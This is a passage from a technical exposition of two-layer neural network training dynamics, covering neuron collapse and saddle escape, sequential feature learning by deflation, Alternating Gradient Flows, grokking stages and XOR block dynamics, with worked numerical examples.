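Suppose instead that the target is $h_k(v_1\cdot x)+h_k(v_2\cdot x)$, with orthogonal feature directions, and that the student neurons also use $h_k$. A neuron with direction $w$ then has correlation $(w\cdot v_1)^k+(w\cdot v_2)^k$ with the target:

| Degree $k$ | Correlation along one feature | Correlation along the bisector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
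| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 |

At degree 3 and above, each feature is a separate peak, while the bisector is not a peak, so isolated neurons separate and the coupon-collector count applies. The ReLU target behaves differently because its degree-1 part dominates.

Even with a high exponent, neurons can collapse onto the average direction if the features are too similar. For two features at an angle $\alpha$, the bisector is itself a peak when $(k-1)\tan^2(\alpha/2)<1$, which holds for angles below 70.5° at degree 3 and below 60° at degree 4. This fits the simulations in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, where correlation loss failed once the directions were too similar. Glasgow and colleagues also warn that training on the correlation loss may converge to a combination of two teacher neurons when the angle between them is small.

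The first step before counting neurons is therefore to compute $\mathbb{E}[y\,x]$. If this vector is nonzero and the inputs are standard Gaussian, isolated ReLU neurons in high dimension first turn toward its direction or the opposite one, depending on the sign of their output weight. A proof of specialization then has to show how the neurons leave these directions.

### The loss of a collapsed network

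At 90°, a short calculation gives the loss at which the collapsed neurons stall. With all weights at zero, the loss is half the average squared label:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[y^2]=\tfrac12\big(0.5+0.5+2\times0.159\big)=0.659 .$$

If every student neuron points along the bisector, the network computes $r\,\varphi(\bar v\cdot x)$, where $r$ is the sum of the neurons' lengths. Its loss is

$$L(r)=0.659-0.755\,r+0.25\,r^2 .$$

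The middle term is the correlation with the labels. The last term is half the network's average squared output. The minimum is at $r=0.755/0.5=1.511$, where

$$L=0.659-0.755^2=0.0885,$$

or about 13% of the initial loss. Only the total length enters the formula, so two collapsed neurons and ten thousand have the same minimum.

With $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0,1)$, the collapsed network predicts 2.14 at the input $(1,1)$, where the label is 2. At $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ the label is 1, but the network predicts 0 because both inputs lie on the boundary where its neurons switch off. The network has learned roughly how large the input is along the bisector, but it cannot detect when only one teacher neuron is active.

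Two student neurons with small starting weights reach this state quickly. A neuron's direction changes at a speed inversely proportional to its length, so short neurons turn toward the bisector almost immediately, before their lengths change much. After that, their total length $r$ follows $dr/dt=1.511-r$. By $t=3$, the total reaches 95% of its final value, and the loss is 0.090.

### How interaction separates the neurons

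Under the squared loss, the direction $\omega_1=w_1/\|w_1\|$ of the first student neuron follows

$$\frac{d\omega_1}{dt}=\frac{1}{2\pi\|w_1\|}\,(I-\omega_1\omega_1^\top)\Big[(\pi-\theta_{11})v_1+(\pi-\theta_{12})v_2-(\pi-\gamma)\,w_2\Big],$$

where $\theta_{11}$ and $\theta_{12}$ are its angles to the teacher neurons and $\gamma$ is its angle to the other student neuron. The first two terms in the brackets come from the target and turn the neuron toward the bisector. The last comes from the interaction and turns it away from the other student neuron, more strongly the longer that neuron is.

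Suppose both neurons have length $s$ and tilt away from the bisector by a small angle $\psi$, one toward $v_1$ and the other toward $v_2$. At 90° the equation becomes

$$\frac{d\psi}{dt}=\Big(1-\frac{0.305}{s}\Big)\psi .$$

While the neurons are shorter than 0.305, the tilt shrinks and they collapse, but once they are longer, the tilt grows. If they start very small, they reach this length at about $t=0.5$, when the loss is still 0.29. The isolated equations therefore predict the wrong direction of motion well before the loss levels off. At the final collapsed length of 0.755 each, the tilt grows at rate 0.596.

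The reversal happens because the effect of overlap on the loss grows with the square of the neurons' length, while the effect of correlation grows only in proportion to it. Tilting the two collapsed neurons by 20° in opposite directions, without changing their lengths, reduces the correlation with the labels from 1.141 to 1.113, which raises the loss by 0.028. The tilt also reduces the overlap between the neurons, which lowers the loss by 0.057, so the total falls from 0.0885 to about 0.060. If each neuron has length 0.1, the same tilt raises the loss by 0.0037 through lower correlation and lowers it by only 0.0010 through reduced overlap, so the total rises.

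The collapsed state is therefore a saddle. Tilting both neurons in the same direction raises the loss, while tilting them in opposite directions lowers it. Transferring length from one neuron to the other doesn't change the loss, since the output depends only on their total length. Because the slope is zero at the saddle, the neurons leave it only if they already differ slightly, so two neurons with identical starting weights would stay identical.

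The neurons can also separate in an unhelpful direction. In three or more dimensions, tilting them out of the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ also reduces their overlap. This tilt grows at half the rate of the useful one and leads toward another saddle. At 90°, solving Li and colleagues' equation for this saddle gives a loss of 0.074, with each neuron about 29° outside the plane. The neurons have separated there, but neither is closer to one teacher neuron than to the other.

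### From the saddle to specialization

For angles up to 90°, Li and colleagues classify every stationary point at which both student neurons have nonzero length. Each one is either an exact match to the teacher or a saddle with a direction of decreasing loss, so the network has no false minimum. This settles Tian's 2017 conjecture for these angles.

Gradient flow then converges to the teacher from almost every starting point, with one student neuron matching each teacher neuron. This result does not require a small initialization, but it also does not bound the training time.

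A second theorem gives the time needed to leave the saddle. Let $r_0$ be the average starting length of the two neurons, $a_0$ their initial separation along the splitting direction, and $\mu$ the growth rate of the useful tilt at the saddle. Up to a bounded error, the time until the neurons have moved a fixed small distance from the bisector is

$$T\approx\frac1\mu\log\frac{r_0^{\,\mu}}{a_0}.$$

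The theorem requires several conditions on the starting weights:

- The two neurons have comparable lengths, and $r_0\sqrt d$ is small even after multiplication by a logarithmic factor.
- The initial separation $a_0$ is at least of order $r_0/\sqrt d$, the typical size of one coordinate.
- Both neurons have a positive component along the bisector, and their components along the splitting direction have opposite signs.

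Independent Gaussian weights satisfy the sign conditions with probability 1/8. For small enough weights, all the conditions hold at once with a probability that does not shrink as the dimension grows. Proving a bound that holds with high probability from random initialization is still an open problem.

At 90°, $\mu=0.596$. With $a_0=r_0/\sqrt d$, $d=100$ and $r_0=10^{-4}$, the formula gives about 10 units of time. Raising the dimension to 10,000 adds 3.9 units, and making the starting weights ten times smaller adds 1.6. Smaller starting weights make the isolated equations more accurate at the start, but they also make the neurons collapse more completely and separate more slowly.

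In simulations with Gaussian weights of fixed standard deviation $10^{-4}$, Li and colleagues found that the escape time grew by about half the logarithm of the dimension, as the theory predicts. The additional time to reach the teacher was almost the same in every dimension. These results support the predicted scaling for random starts that the theorem does not fully cover.

The physicists Saad and Solla observed the same sequence decades earlier in *On-line Learning in Soft Committee Machines* (1995). They studied two-layer networks whose output weights all equal 1, using differential equations for the overlaps between student and teacher neurons. The error stays on a plateau while the student neurons remain nearly interchangeable, and falls again once small differences between them grow and they specialize. Li and colleagues identify the saddle point that causes such a plateau for two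 ReLU neurons and prove how training leaves it.

### Targets that require neurons to spread out

Isolated neurons can also fail when the target has a single feature and every neuron finds it. Glasgow and colleagues point out that correlation loss is insufficient when the student's activation differs from the link function, the one-dimensional function that maps the feature's value to a label. In one of their simulations, the target is $0.8h_4+0.6h_6$ along a direction $w^\star$, and the student neurons have length 1 and activation $h_4+h_6$.

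For a neuron with alignment $\alpha$ to $w^\star$, the correlation with the target is a sum of positive multiples of $\alpha^4$ and $\alpha^6$. This sum is largest at $\alpha=\pm1$, so the correlation loss is lowest when every neuron is fully aligned. The activation is even, so all the aligned neurons compute the same function, and their average is $h_4+h_6$ along $w^\star$. With normalized polynomials, the target has average square 1 and the squared error is $0.2^2+0.4^2=0.2$. Scaling the output by the best constant, 0.7, still leaves an error of 0.02, because scaling doesn't change the ratio between the coefficients of the two polynomials.

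To change that ratio, some neurons have to tilt away from the feature. A neuron with an alignment of 0.9 contributes $0.9^4=0.66$ of its degree-4 part along $w^\star$ but only $0.9^6=0.53$ of its degree-6 part. The ratio is then 0.81, which is closer to the target's 0.75 than the aligned neurons' ratio of 1. But a tilted neuron also adds components in other directions, which other neurons have to offset. Each neuron's best position therefore depends on where the others are, and only the interaction term carries that information.

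Glasgow and colleagues expect the best arrangement here to be a continuous spread of directions instead of a few points. A wider network could represent such a spread, but isolated dynamics would still move all the neurons to $\pm w^\star$. Layer-wise training can avoid the problem if the neurons differ in some other way. For example, Oko and colleagues use random biases, which give aligned neurons different responses. The second stage of training can then combine these responses to fit an unknown link function.

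### Early alignment that leaves too few directions

On a finite dataset, early alignment can prevent the network from ever fitting the data. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) prove this for a family of three-point datasets in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*. One of these datasets has inputs $(-0.9,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.9,1)$ with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. The second coordinate is constant and acts as a bias, and the labels form a V shape when plotted against the first. Two ReLU neurons with output weight 1 and input weights $(1.056,\,0.05)$ and $(-1.056,\,0.05)$ fit it exactly.

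Isolated neurons with positive output weights move away from those two directions. Every pair of inputs has a positive inner product and every label is positive, so a neuron that starts active on any of the three points soon becomes active on all of them. It then aligns with the label-weighted average of the inputs, which points along $(0,1)$. Neurons that are inactive on all three points never move.

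The aligned neurons then grow together and fit the data as well as a linear function can. By symmetry, the best linear fit predicts the mean label, 0.7, at every point. The loss is 0.09, compared with 0.335 at zero weights, and the network stays at this fit permanently.

The network does not escape the way the two-ReLU student does, because splitting the neurons does not reduce the loss here. With Gaussian inputs, tilting two neurons apart changes the output for inputs between their boundaries. The three-point dataset has no inputs in that region. As long as all the neurons are active on all three points, the network's predictions depend only on the sum $\sum_j a_jw_j$, which small opposite tilts leave unchanged.

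At the linear fit, the residuals are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A neuron with a positive output weight that was active only on the right-hand side could reduce them by growing, but early alignment has already turned every neuron with a positive output weight toward $(0,1)$. Neurons with negative output weights may still point in other directions, but their growth would raise the loss.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that this happens at any width, including in the limit of infinitely many neurons. They initialize the weights at size $\lambda/\sqrt m$, so the output bound $m\varepsilon^2$ from the tracking argument becomes $\lambda^2$, and the required $\lambda$ depends only on the data. A wide network starts with neurons in every direction, but alignment can remove the useful ones before the output is large enough to show which they are.

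The failure depends on details of the setup. The theorem assumes that each output weight starts at least as large as the length of its neuron's input-weight vector, so that its sign never changes. If the input weights are larger, some output weights change sign early in training, and the neurons keep enough different directions to fit these three points. A sufficiently wide network with the leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, also fits them. But in a more complicated simulation, Boursier and Flammarion found that a network that started with larger input weights still got stuck, ending up equivalent to 5 neurons when fitting the data required 8.

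Failing to fit the training labels can be useful when they contain noise. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks*, a later paper by the same researchers, studies a linear teacher with noisy labels. It proves that, with at least order $d^3\log d$ examples, a network of any width converges to nearly the ordinary least-squares fit and does not go on to fit the noise. The proof excludes inputs nearly perpendicular to the teacher direction, but the experiments use ordinary Gaussian inputs.

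In those experiments, networks of 10,000 neurons with five-dimensional inputs fitted every noisy label when the training set was small. Above about 3,000 examples, they no longer fitted every label, and their test loss was close to the noise level. The share of neurons with an alignment of at least 0.9 with the least-squares direction or its opposite rose from 31% with 500 examples to 91% with 5,000. The few unaligned neurons grew later in training and fitted a few individual points, with little effect on the test loss.

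With more examples, neurons end up in fewer final directions because the sum that steers each neuron approaches its population average. For a linear teacher, that average allows only two directions. In the three-point example, the same reduction removes a direction needed to fit the labels. But with orthogonal inputs, the number of available directions grows like $2^n$ with the number of examples $n$. Inputs can be orthogonal only when there are no more examples than dimensions.

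## Learning features one after another

Once some neurons have grown, the network's output is no longer close to zero, and the isolated equations stop describing the remaining neurons. A proof can continue if the grown neurons have fitted their features completely, because the residual then contains only the features not yet learned. The small neurons again move almost independently, with the residual taking the place of the labels. Ren and colleagues prove that training on the squared loss learns features in this way when the target has many orthogonal features.

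### How a fitted feature drops out

The target is $\sum_{c=1}^K\lambda_c\,\varphi(v_c\cdot x)$, where the feature directions $v_c$ are orthonormal, the strengths satisfy $\lambda_c\ge0$, and the inputs $x$ are standard Gaussian. The student uses the same activation and ties each neuron's output weight to the length of its weight vector $w_j$, so it computes $f(x)=\sum_j\|w_j\|^2\varphi(\omega_j\cdot x)$, where $\omega_j$ is the direction of $w_j$.

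Take $\varphi=h_4$, and suppose that some neurons have already aligned exactly with a feature. Let $s_c$ be the squared length of the neuron on feature $c$, or zero if there is none. If the output of all the other neurons is negligible, Ren and colleagues' gradient formula gives the following equation for a small neuron's overlap $\alpha_c=\omega\cdot v_c$:

$$\frac{d\alpha_c}{dt}=4(\lambda_c-s_c)\,\alpha_c^3-4\alpha_c\sum_{b=1}^K(\lambda_b-s_b)\,\alpha_b^4 .$$

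When every $s_c$ is zero, these are the isolated dynamics. A grown neuron changes them only by reducing the strength of its own feature from $\lambda_c$ to $\lambda_c-s_c$. The neuron's squared length $s_c$ follows $ds_c/dt=4s_c(\lambda_c-s_c)$, so it stops growing at $s_c=\lambda_c$, and the feature then disappears from the equation. This process is called deflation, after a tensor decomposition method that finds one component, subtracts it and searches for the next.

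While the overlap is small, the sum is negligible and the squared overlap $q=\alpha_c^2$ with an unfitted feature follows $dq/dt=8\lambda_c q^2$. The solution is

$$q(t)=\frac{q(0)}{1-t/T},\qquad T=\frac{1}{8\lambda_c\,q(0)} .$$

The squared overlap has only doubled at half of the time $T$. It has grown tenfold at 90% of $T$ and a hundredfold at 99%, so almost all of the alignment happens in a short interval around $T$. For an activation with information exponent $k$ and degree-$k$ Hermite coefficient $b_k$, the learning time is

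$$T=\frac{1}{k(k-2)\,b_k^2\,\lambda_c\,\alpha_c(0)^{k-2}} .$$

This is the escape time of a single neuron with its constants restored.

The neuron stays short during the wait. With $h_4$, its squared length grows only about tenfold by the time $\alpha_c^2$ reaches 0.99, then grows exponentially at rate $4\lambda_c$. In high dimension, the exponential growth takes much less time than the wait, so the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly by $\lambda_c^2/2$.

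### Which neuron learns which feature

The learning-time formula also determines which neuron fits which feature. Suppose two features have strengths 1 and 0.5, and three neurons start with these squared overlaps:

| Neuron | Squared overlap with feature 1 | Squared overlap with feature 2 | Learning time for feature 1 | Learning time for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.006 | 0.001 | 20.8 | 250 |
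| B | 0.003 | 0.004 | 41.7 | 62.5 |
| C | 0.0015 | 0.002 | 83.3 | 125 |

Under the isolated dynamics, all three neurons align with feature 1, because each has a shorter learning time for it. Under the squared loss, a procedure that Ren and colleagues call greedy maximum selection gives the outcome. It picks the smallest time in the table, removes that neuron and that feature, and repeats. Neuron A therefore learns feature 1, neuron B learns feature 2, and neuron C stays unused.

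Neuron B changes course because feature 1 disappears before neuron B can align with it. If every neuron starts at length $10^{-6}$, neuron A aligns with feature 1 at about $t=22$ and has fitted half of it by $t=28$. By then, neuron B's squared overlap with feature 1 is only about 0.009, and this overlap soon stops growing.

Deflation also limits how small the initialization can be. If the neurons in this example started shorter than about $10^{-18}$, neuron A would take so long to grow that neuron B would align with feature 1 too. The theorem uses a starting length of $d^{-C}$ for a large constant $C$, so the growth time is proportional to $\log d$, while the learning time grows like a power of $d$.

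Near ties are the main difficulty in the proof. If a competing neuron's learning time is longer by a fraction $\delta$, its squared overlap has grown by a factor of $1+1/\delta$ by the time the faster neuron aligns. A 10% gap gives a factor of 11, but the proof allows for much smaller gaps in order to cover all pairs at once. With 10 features, 100 neurons and a 1% failure probability, the guaranteed gap between two neurons competing for a feature is about $2.6\times10^{-8}$, which gives a factor of about 40 million. The starting overlaps must be small enough to remain small after such growth, so the theorem requires a very large input dimension.

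### From sudden drops to a smooth curve

Each feature produces a sudden drop in the loss, but many drops of different sizes can add up to a power law. Suppose the strengths are $\lambda_c=c^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1/2$, and every feature has a neuron with the same starting overlap. Feature $c$ then has a learning time proportional to $c^\beta$. After the first $c$ features, the remaining loss is proportional to

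$$\sum_{b>c}b^{-2\beta}\approx\frac{c^{1-2\beta}}{2\beta-1},$$

so the loss falls in proportion to $t^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}$. For $\beta=1$, this is $1/t$:

| Time, in units of the first learning time | Features learned | Remaining sum of squared strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.645 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.00995 |

The first drop removes 61% of the loss, but the hundredth removes only about 1% of what is left, so the curve looks smooth by then. It levels off when the network has no neurons left to learn new features. A student of width $m$ learns about $m$ features, up to logarithmic factors, which leaves a loss of order $m^{1-2\beta}$.

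These exponents assume a fixed step size. Weaker features need smaller steps, because sampling noise would otherwise overwhelm their signal. If the step size suits the weakest feature learnable within the training budget, the number of examples needed for feature $c$ grows like $c^{2\beta}$. For $\beta=1$, learning ten times as many features takes a hundred times as many examples.

Ren and colleagues compared the idealized curve with full gradient descent on the population loss, using 1,024 features in 2,048 dimensions, activation $h_4$ and $\beta=0.8$. If neurons learned fully independently, the best achievable loss would scale as the inverse cube root of compute, measured as width times training steps. The trained networks roughly followed this slope, though their loss fell slightly faster because the number of features is finite. The simulation is far outside the range of dimensions that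 the theorem covers, so the mechanism seems to hold more broadly than has been proved.

### What the proof needs

The proof assumes that certain bounds hold up to some time and shows that none of them can be the first to fail. These bounds require every neuron above a small length to be closely aligned with its matched feature, and all overlaps between unmatched neurons and features to stay small. The equation for a small neuron then has three sources of error: the imperfect alignment of the fitted neurons, the combined output of the neurons that have not aligned, and the small unmatched overlaps.

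Several assumptions keep these errors small:

- **Orthonormal feature directions and standard Gaussian inputs.** A neuron that fits one feature then leaves the signal from the others unchanged. With similar directions, even the isolated neurons may settle on a mixture.
- **An even activation.** A neuron can then align with $v_c$ or $-v_c$, so none starts on the wrong side.
- **Output weights tied to neuron length.** This makes a neuron grow only after it aligns. Ren and colleagues expect a similar proof to work for separately trained output weights.
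- **An information exponent above 2.** Since the activation is even, the exponent is at least 4.

With exponent 2, a neuron's squared overlaps grow exponentially, and its overlaps with two equally strong features stay in the same ratio, so the neuron ends at a mixture of the two. If the strengths differ, neurons can still learn the features one after another. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* describes this case with leading-order equations. In these equations, neurons learn the directions in decreasing order of correlation with the target, with sharp transitions between plateaus.

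### Alternating Gradient Flows

The same pattern can be written as an algorithm for more general two-layer networks. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, divide the neurons into dormant ones, which are close to zero, and active ones, which determine the output. A dormant neuron's utility is the correlation between its output and the current residual $r$,

$$U=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,a\,\varphi(w\cdot x)\big].$$

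This is the neuron's term in the correlation loss with the opposite sign and with the residual in place of the labels. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with every neuron dormant, so the residual equals the labels.
2. Let each dormant neuron turn independently toward higher utility, and keep track of how much it grows.
3. When the first dormant neuron reaches length 1, make it active.
4. Train all the active neurons jointly until the loss stops falling, with the dormant neurons set to zero.
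5. Recompute the residual and return to step 2. The dormant neurons keep their current lengths and directions.

The algorithm stops when it reaches a local minimum of the loss or when no dormant neurons remain. Joint training can shrink an active neuron to nearly zero, which makes it dormant again.

For a ReLU network, the logarithm of a dormant neuron's length grows at a rate of twice its utility at unit length. Suppose two neurons start at length $10^{-6}$ and align immediately, with utilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The stronger neuron becomes active at $t=13.8$. If fitting its feature leaves the weaker neuron's utility unchanged, the weaker neuron becomes active at $t=23$. If the fit halves that utility to 0.15, the weaker neuron becomes active at $t=32$ instead. The joint step therefore allows features to overlap, whereas Ren and colleagues' proof requires each feature to disappear without affecting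 the rest.

As the starting weight scale $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the waits grow in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while the joint step takes about the same time. In the limit of small $\varepsilon$, the loss curve becomes a staircase. With a quadratic activation, the waits grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, and neurons take as long to turn as to grow. The starting directions then still affect which neuron activates first.

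How much is proved depends on the network:

| Network | Features learned | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear network, with one pair of weights per input coordinate | Individual input coordinates | Proof that the algorithm matches gradient flow as $\varepsilon\to0$ |
| Fully connected linear network | One direction at a time | Conjecture, supported by simulations |
| Linear transformer with attention only | Principal components of the inputs | Agreement with earlier results, with lower bounds on the waiting times |
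| Quadratic network for modular addition | Frequencies | Proofs for the separate steps, under a simplifying assumption |
| Two-layer networks in general | Depends on the task | Open |

In the fully connected linear network, Kunin and colleagues apply the algorithm to orthogonal pairs of input and output directions, which are the independent units. Individual neurons are not independent units because one can mix the hidden neurons and undo the mixing in the output layer without changing the function. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that such networks learn one singular direction at a time. Each direction appears at a time inversely proportional to its singular value, after the network stays near a saddle for a period that grows with the logarithm of one over the initialization scale.

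For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represent each number by a shifted copy of a fixed list of $p$ values. They prove that a dormant neuron's utility is highest when its weights form waves at the strongest frequency in this list. A group of at least six neurons with suitable phases can fit that frequency completely, and the utility of the remaining neurons then has the same form without that frequency. The proof assumes that the whole group activates together, whereas the algorithm activates one neuron at a time.

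In a simulation with $p=20$ and 18 neurons, the list contained three frequencies of magnitude 10, 5 and 2.5. The predicted loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then 0.31 and finally 0. Halving a frequency's magnitude multiplies the lower bound on its waiting time by eight, so the drops in loss are far apart. The trained network learned the frequencies in the predicted order. The usual encoding, a single 1 among zeros, gives all frequencies the same magnitude, so this ordering disappears. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) studies a broader family of tasks, in which a network combines a sequence of elements from a finite group, also in the limit where the starting weights go to zero.

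The algorithm does not guarantee that the network learns every feature. On the three-point dataset of Boursier and Flammarion, the cycle ends at the best linear fit because early alignment leaves no dormant neuron with positive utility.

### Independence after the network has fitted its training data

Neurons can also move independently when the output is large. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) finds such a period in networks that grok, which means they first memorize their training data and only much later predict new examples correctly. The paper divides training into three stages.

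In the lazy stage, the hidden weights stay close to their random starting values while the output layer learns to fit the training labels. In a wide network, under conditions on the inputs, the hidden activations for different training examples are nearly orthogonal after centering. Once the output layer has converged, each neuron's output weights are therefore proportional to the correlation between its activations and the labels, and the residual is a scaled-down copy of the labels. A hidden neuron's gradient combines its output weights with the residual, so it depends only on that neuron and the labels.

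Weight decay, a penalty that continually shrinks the weights, keeps this residual from vanishing. With weight decay $\eta$ and width $m$, the output layer leaves a fraction $\eta/(c\,m+\eta)$ of the labels unfitted, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the activation. If $c\,m$ is 99 times $\eta$, the residual is 1% of the labels. Without weight decay, the residual goes to zero and the hidden neurons stop receiving a signal. They can still learn before the output layer converges, while the signal is stronger, so a large learning rate or small initial weights can produce grokking without weight decay.

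Tian tested this on addition modulo 71, using a network of 2,048 neurons trained on 2,016 of the 5,041 possible pairs. Over 15 random seeds, the network generalized with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) finds a similar sequence in wide ReLU networks. While the network is still close to its initial state, the residual quickly approaches a nonzero value sustained by weight decay. This residual then drives the neurons' later motion.

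In the independent stage, each hidden neuron follows gradient ascent on the energy function

$$E(w)=\tfrac12\big\|\tilde Y^{\top}\varphi(Xw)\big\|^2 .$$

The rows of $X$ are the training inputs, and the columns of $\tilde Y$ are the centered labels, one column per class. The energy is therefore half the sum of the neuron's squared correlations with the classes. For addition modulo an odd number $p$ with activation $t^2$, Tian proves that every local maximum on the unit sphere contains a single frequency and that all the maxima have the same energy. These maxima exist when the training data contain all $p^2$ pairs, and with high probability they remain when the data contain only a random sample of order $p\log p$ pairs.

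The coupon-collector count applies to this stage. For a prime $p$, multiplying all numbers by the same nonzero factor modulo $p$ permutes the frequencies, so the frequencies have basins of equal size when the training data includes all pairs. For $p=71$ there are 35 frequencies, and 286 random neurons cover all of them with 99% probability.

The interactive stage begins when the hidden weights have changed enough that the activations are no longer nearly orthogonal. Neurons with similar activations then push each other apart. Tian also proves that if the hidden layer has learned only some of the frequencies, the modified energy function has local maxima only at the missing ones. This change in the energy function is the counterpart of deflation, and it redirects neurons that have not yet settled.

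The Muon optimizer can strengthen this effect. It gives all independent directions in a weight matrix's gradient the same size, which reduces the pull toward directions that other neurons already occupy. In Tian's simplified model, which trains neurons one at a time from a particular heavy-tailed distribution, this can reduce the average number of neurons needed to find 25 equally likely features from 95 to 43.

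The three stages have separate proofs, and no single theorem covers all of them. But the theory shows that a residual proportional to the labels makes neurons independent, just as a small output does, even when the network already fits its training data almost perfectly.

### XOR: from single neurons to blocks

Sometimes the neurons interact before any feature is fitted, and a proof has to describe groups of neurons instead of individual ones. Braun and Imaizumi (2026) study such a case in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the label is $-1$ if the first two coordinates have the same sign and $+1$ otherwise. Many inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes. The ReLU network's output is divided by $m$, and stochastic gradient descent trains both layers together on the logistic loss.

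Early in training, the network's output is small and the neurons move almost independently. Neurons with positive output weights turn toward $\mu_1=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ or $-\mu_1$, and those with negative output weights turn toward $\mu_2=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ or $-\mu_2$. Later in this phase, the neurons grow at noticeably different rates depending on their random initialization, so no single neuron is typical of the rest.

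Braun and Imaizumi therefore group the neurons into four blocks, one for each direction. A block's mass is the average, over its neurons, of the output weight's size times the length of the weight vector's component along the block's direction. While the neurons are independent, a rotation maps one block's distribution onto another's, so all four have the same expected mass. Because averages over many independent neurons stay close to their expected values, the blocks enter the next phase with nearly equal masses.

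Interactions then become important, but a single number $N$, the common mass, describes the network approximately:

$$f(x)\approx N\big(|\mu_1\cdot x|-|\mu_2\cdot x|\big)=-\sqrt2\,N\,\mathrm{sign}(x_1x_2)\,\min(|x_1|,|x_2|).$$

The output has the correct sign everywhere, and its magnitude grows with distance from the boundary. The relative growth rate of $N$ is roughly constant at first, then falls like $N^{-3}$ because the network already classifies most inputs confidently. In this later phase, $N$ takes about eight times as long to grow from 10 to 20 as from 5 to 10.

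The final guarantee is numerically weak. The expected loss is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\log\log d}$, which is about 0.62 for a million dimensions, even before including the unknown constant. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.39. More usefully, the trained network correctly classifies any input beyond a fixed distance from the boundary with high probability. In a simulation with 400 neurons in 600 dimensions, the four masses stayed approximately equal. With unequal input variances, the network still learned the boundary, but its weights evolved in a less orderly way. Flipping 5% of the labels clearly reduced test performance.

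### Checking a particular target

To decide whether a network can learn a target's features one after another, check three conditions.

**Are the learned features orthogonal to the rest?** The features have to be uncorrelated as functions, and ReLU features can be correlated even when their directions are orthogonal. For $h_k$ features whose directions have overlap $\rho$, a neuron fixed on the first feature grows to $\lambda_1+\lambda_2\rho^k$ instead of $\lambda_1$, because it also absorbs part of the second feature's signal. With $k=4$, it absorbs 0.8% of that signal for $\rho=0.3$ and 41% for $\rho=0.8$.

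Learning times need to be well separated when two neurons compete for the same feature, or when one neuron could learn either of two features. Different neurons can fit different orthogonal features at the same time without harm. For the $h_4$ student, the gap must be longer than about $\frac{1}{4\lambda}\log(\lambda/\varepsilon^2)$, which is the time the faster neuron needs to grow after it aligns. In the three-neuron example, neuron A had fitted most of feature 1 by $t=29$, well before neuron B would have aligned with it at $t=42$.

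**Do the unused neurons stay small?** In Ren and colleagues' setting, the squared lengths of all neurons that have not aligned should add up to well below $\lambda\alpha^{k-1}$, up to constants, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the next feature and $\alpha$ is its matched neuron's overlap with it. For $k=4$ and 10,000-dimensional inputs, a typical overlap is 0.01, so the limit is about $10^{-6}\lambda$. This requirement is cautious because it assumes that all the unused neurons push in the same direction.

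The XOR network fails the separation test because its four blocks grow together and affect one another through the logistic loss. The proof still works because symmetry keeps the blocks' masses nearly equal. If the blocks were unequal, the proof would require tracking four coupled masses instead of one.

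## Standard initialization and surplus neurons

A network can learn every feature even when the isolated-neuron equations misdescribe its training. When the initial weights are of standard size, neurons start to compete before any of them has turned toward a feature, so the equations give the wrong mechanism. When the network has more neurons than the target needs, the equations give the right directions but the wrong final speed.

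### The mean comes first

Zhou and colleagues study the target $\sum_{c=1}^r\varphi(v_c\cdot x)$ with $r$ orthonormal feature directions and standard Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions. The activation is even, for example $\varphi(z)=|z|$, which a pair of ReLU neurons with opposite input weights can produce. The student computes

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\|w_i\|^2\,\varphi(\omega_i\cdot x),$$

where $\omega_i$ is the direction of $w_i$. Under standard initialization, each neuron starts with a length of about 1.

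A sum of absolute values has a large positive mean, and every student neuron also has a positive mean output. Any neuron can therefore help to fit the mean, whatever its direction. Let the total mass $M$ be the average of $\|w_i\|^2$ over the neurons, and let $c_k$ be the degree-$k$ Hermite coefficient of $\varphi$. Early in training,

$$\frac{dM}{dt}\approx4c_0^2\,M(r-M).$$

The mass starts at 1 and fits the mean when it reaches $r$. For $\varphi(z)=|z|$, we have $c_0^2=2/\pi$, so with 20 features the mass comes within 1% of $r$ by $t=0.15$. Until then, all neurons grow by nearly the same factor and barely change direction.

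An isolated neuron would continue to grow at the initial rate. With 20 features in 2,000 dimensions, about 1% of its squared length starts in the subspace that the features span. This share would take 3.6 units of time to reach one half, and by then the neuron's squared length would have grown by a factor of about $10^{80}$. For the output to stay negligible that long, the starting lengths would have to be below $10^{-40}$. Shrinking the initial weights is therefore not a practical way to restore independence for this target.

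### Competition between two groups

Once the network has fitted the mean, the degree-2 part of the target gives the strongest signal. In coordinates along the features, this part equals $c_2\sum_{j\le r}(x_j^2-1)/\sqrt2$, so it depends only on the length of the input's projection onto their subspace. It can therefore move neurons into the subspace, but not toward any particular feature.

Without weight decay, coordinate $k$ of a neuron's weight vector, written $w_k$, approximately follows

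$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\Big[2c_0^2(r-M)+2c_2^2\big(\mathbf 1\{k\le r\}-\overline{w_k^2}\big)\Big],$$

where $\overline{w_k^2}$ is the average of $w_k^2$ over all neurons. The first term is the error in the mean, and the second is the error in the degree-2 part. Let $p$ be the mass inside the subspace divided by $r$, and $q$ the mass outside it divided by $r$. If irrelevant coordinates far outnumber the features, each holds too little mass for its own average to matter. Multiplying by $2w_k$ and averaging over each group of coordinates gives

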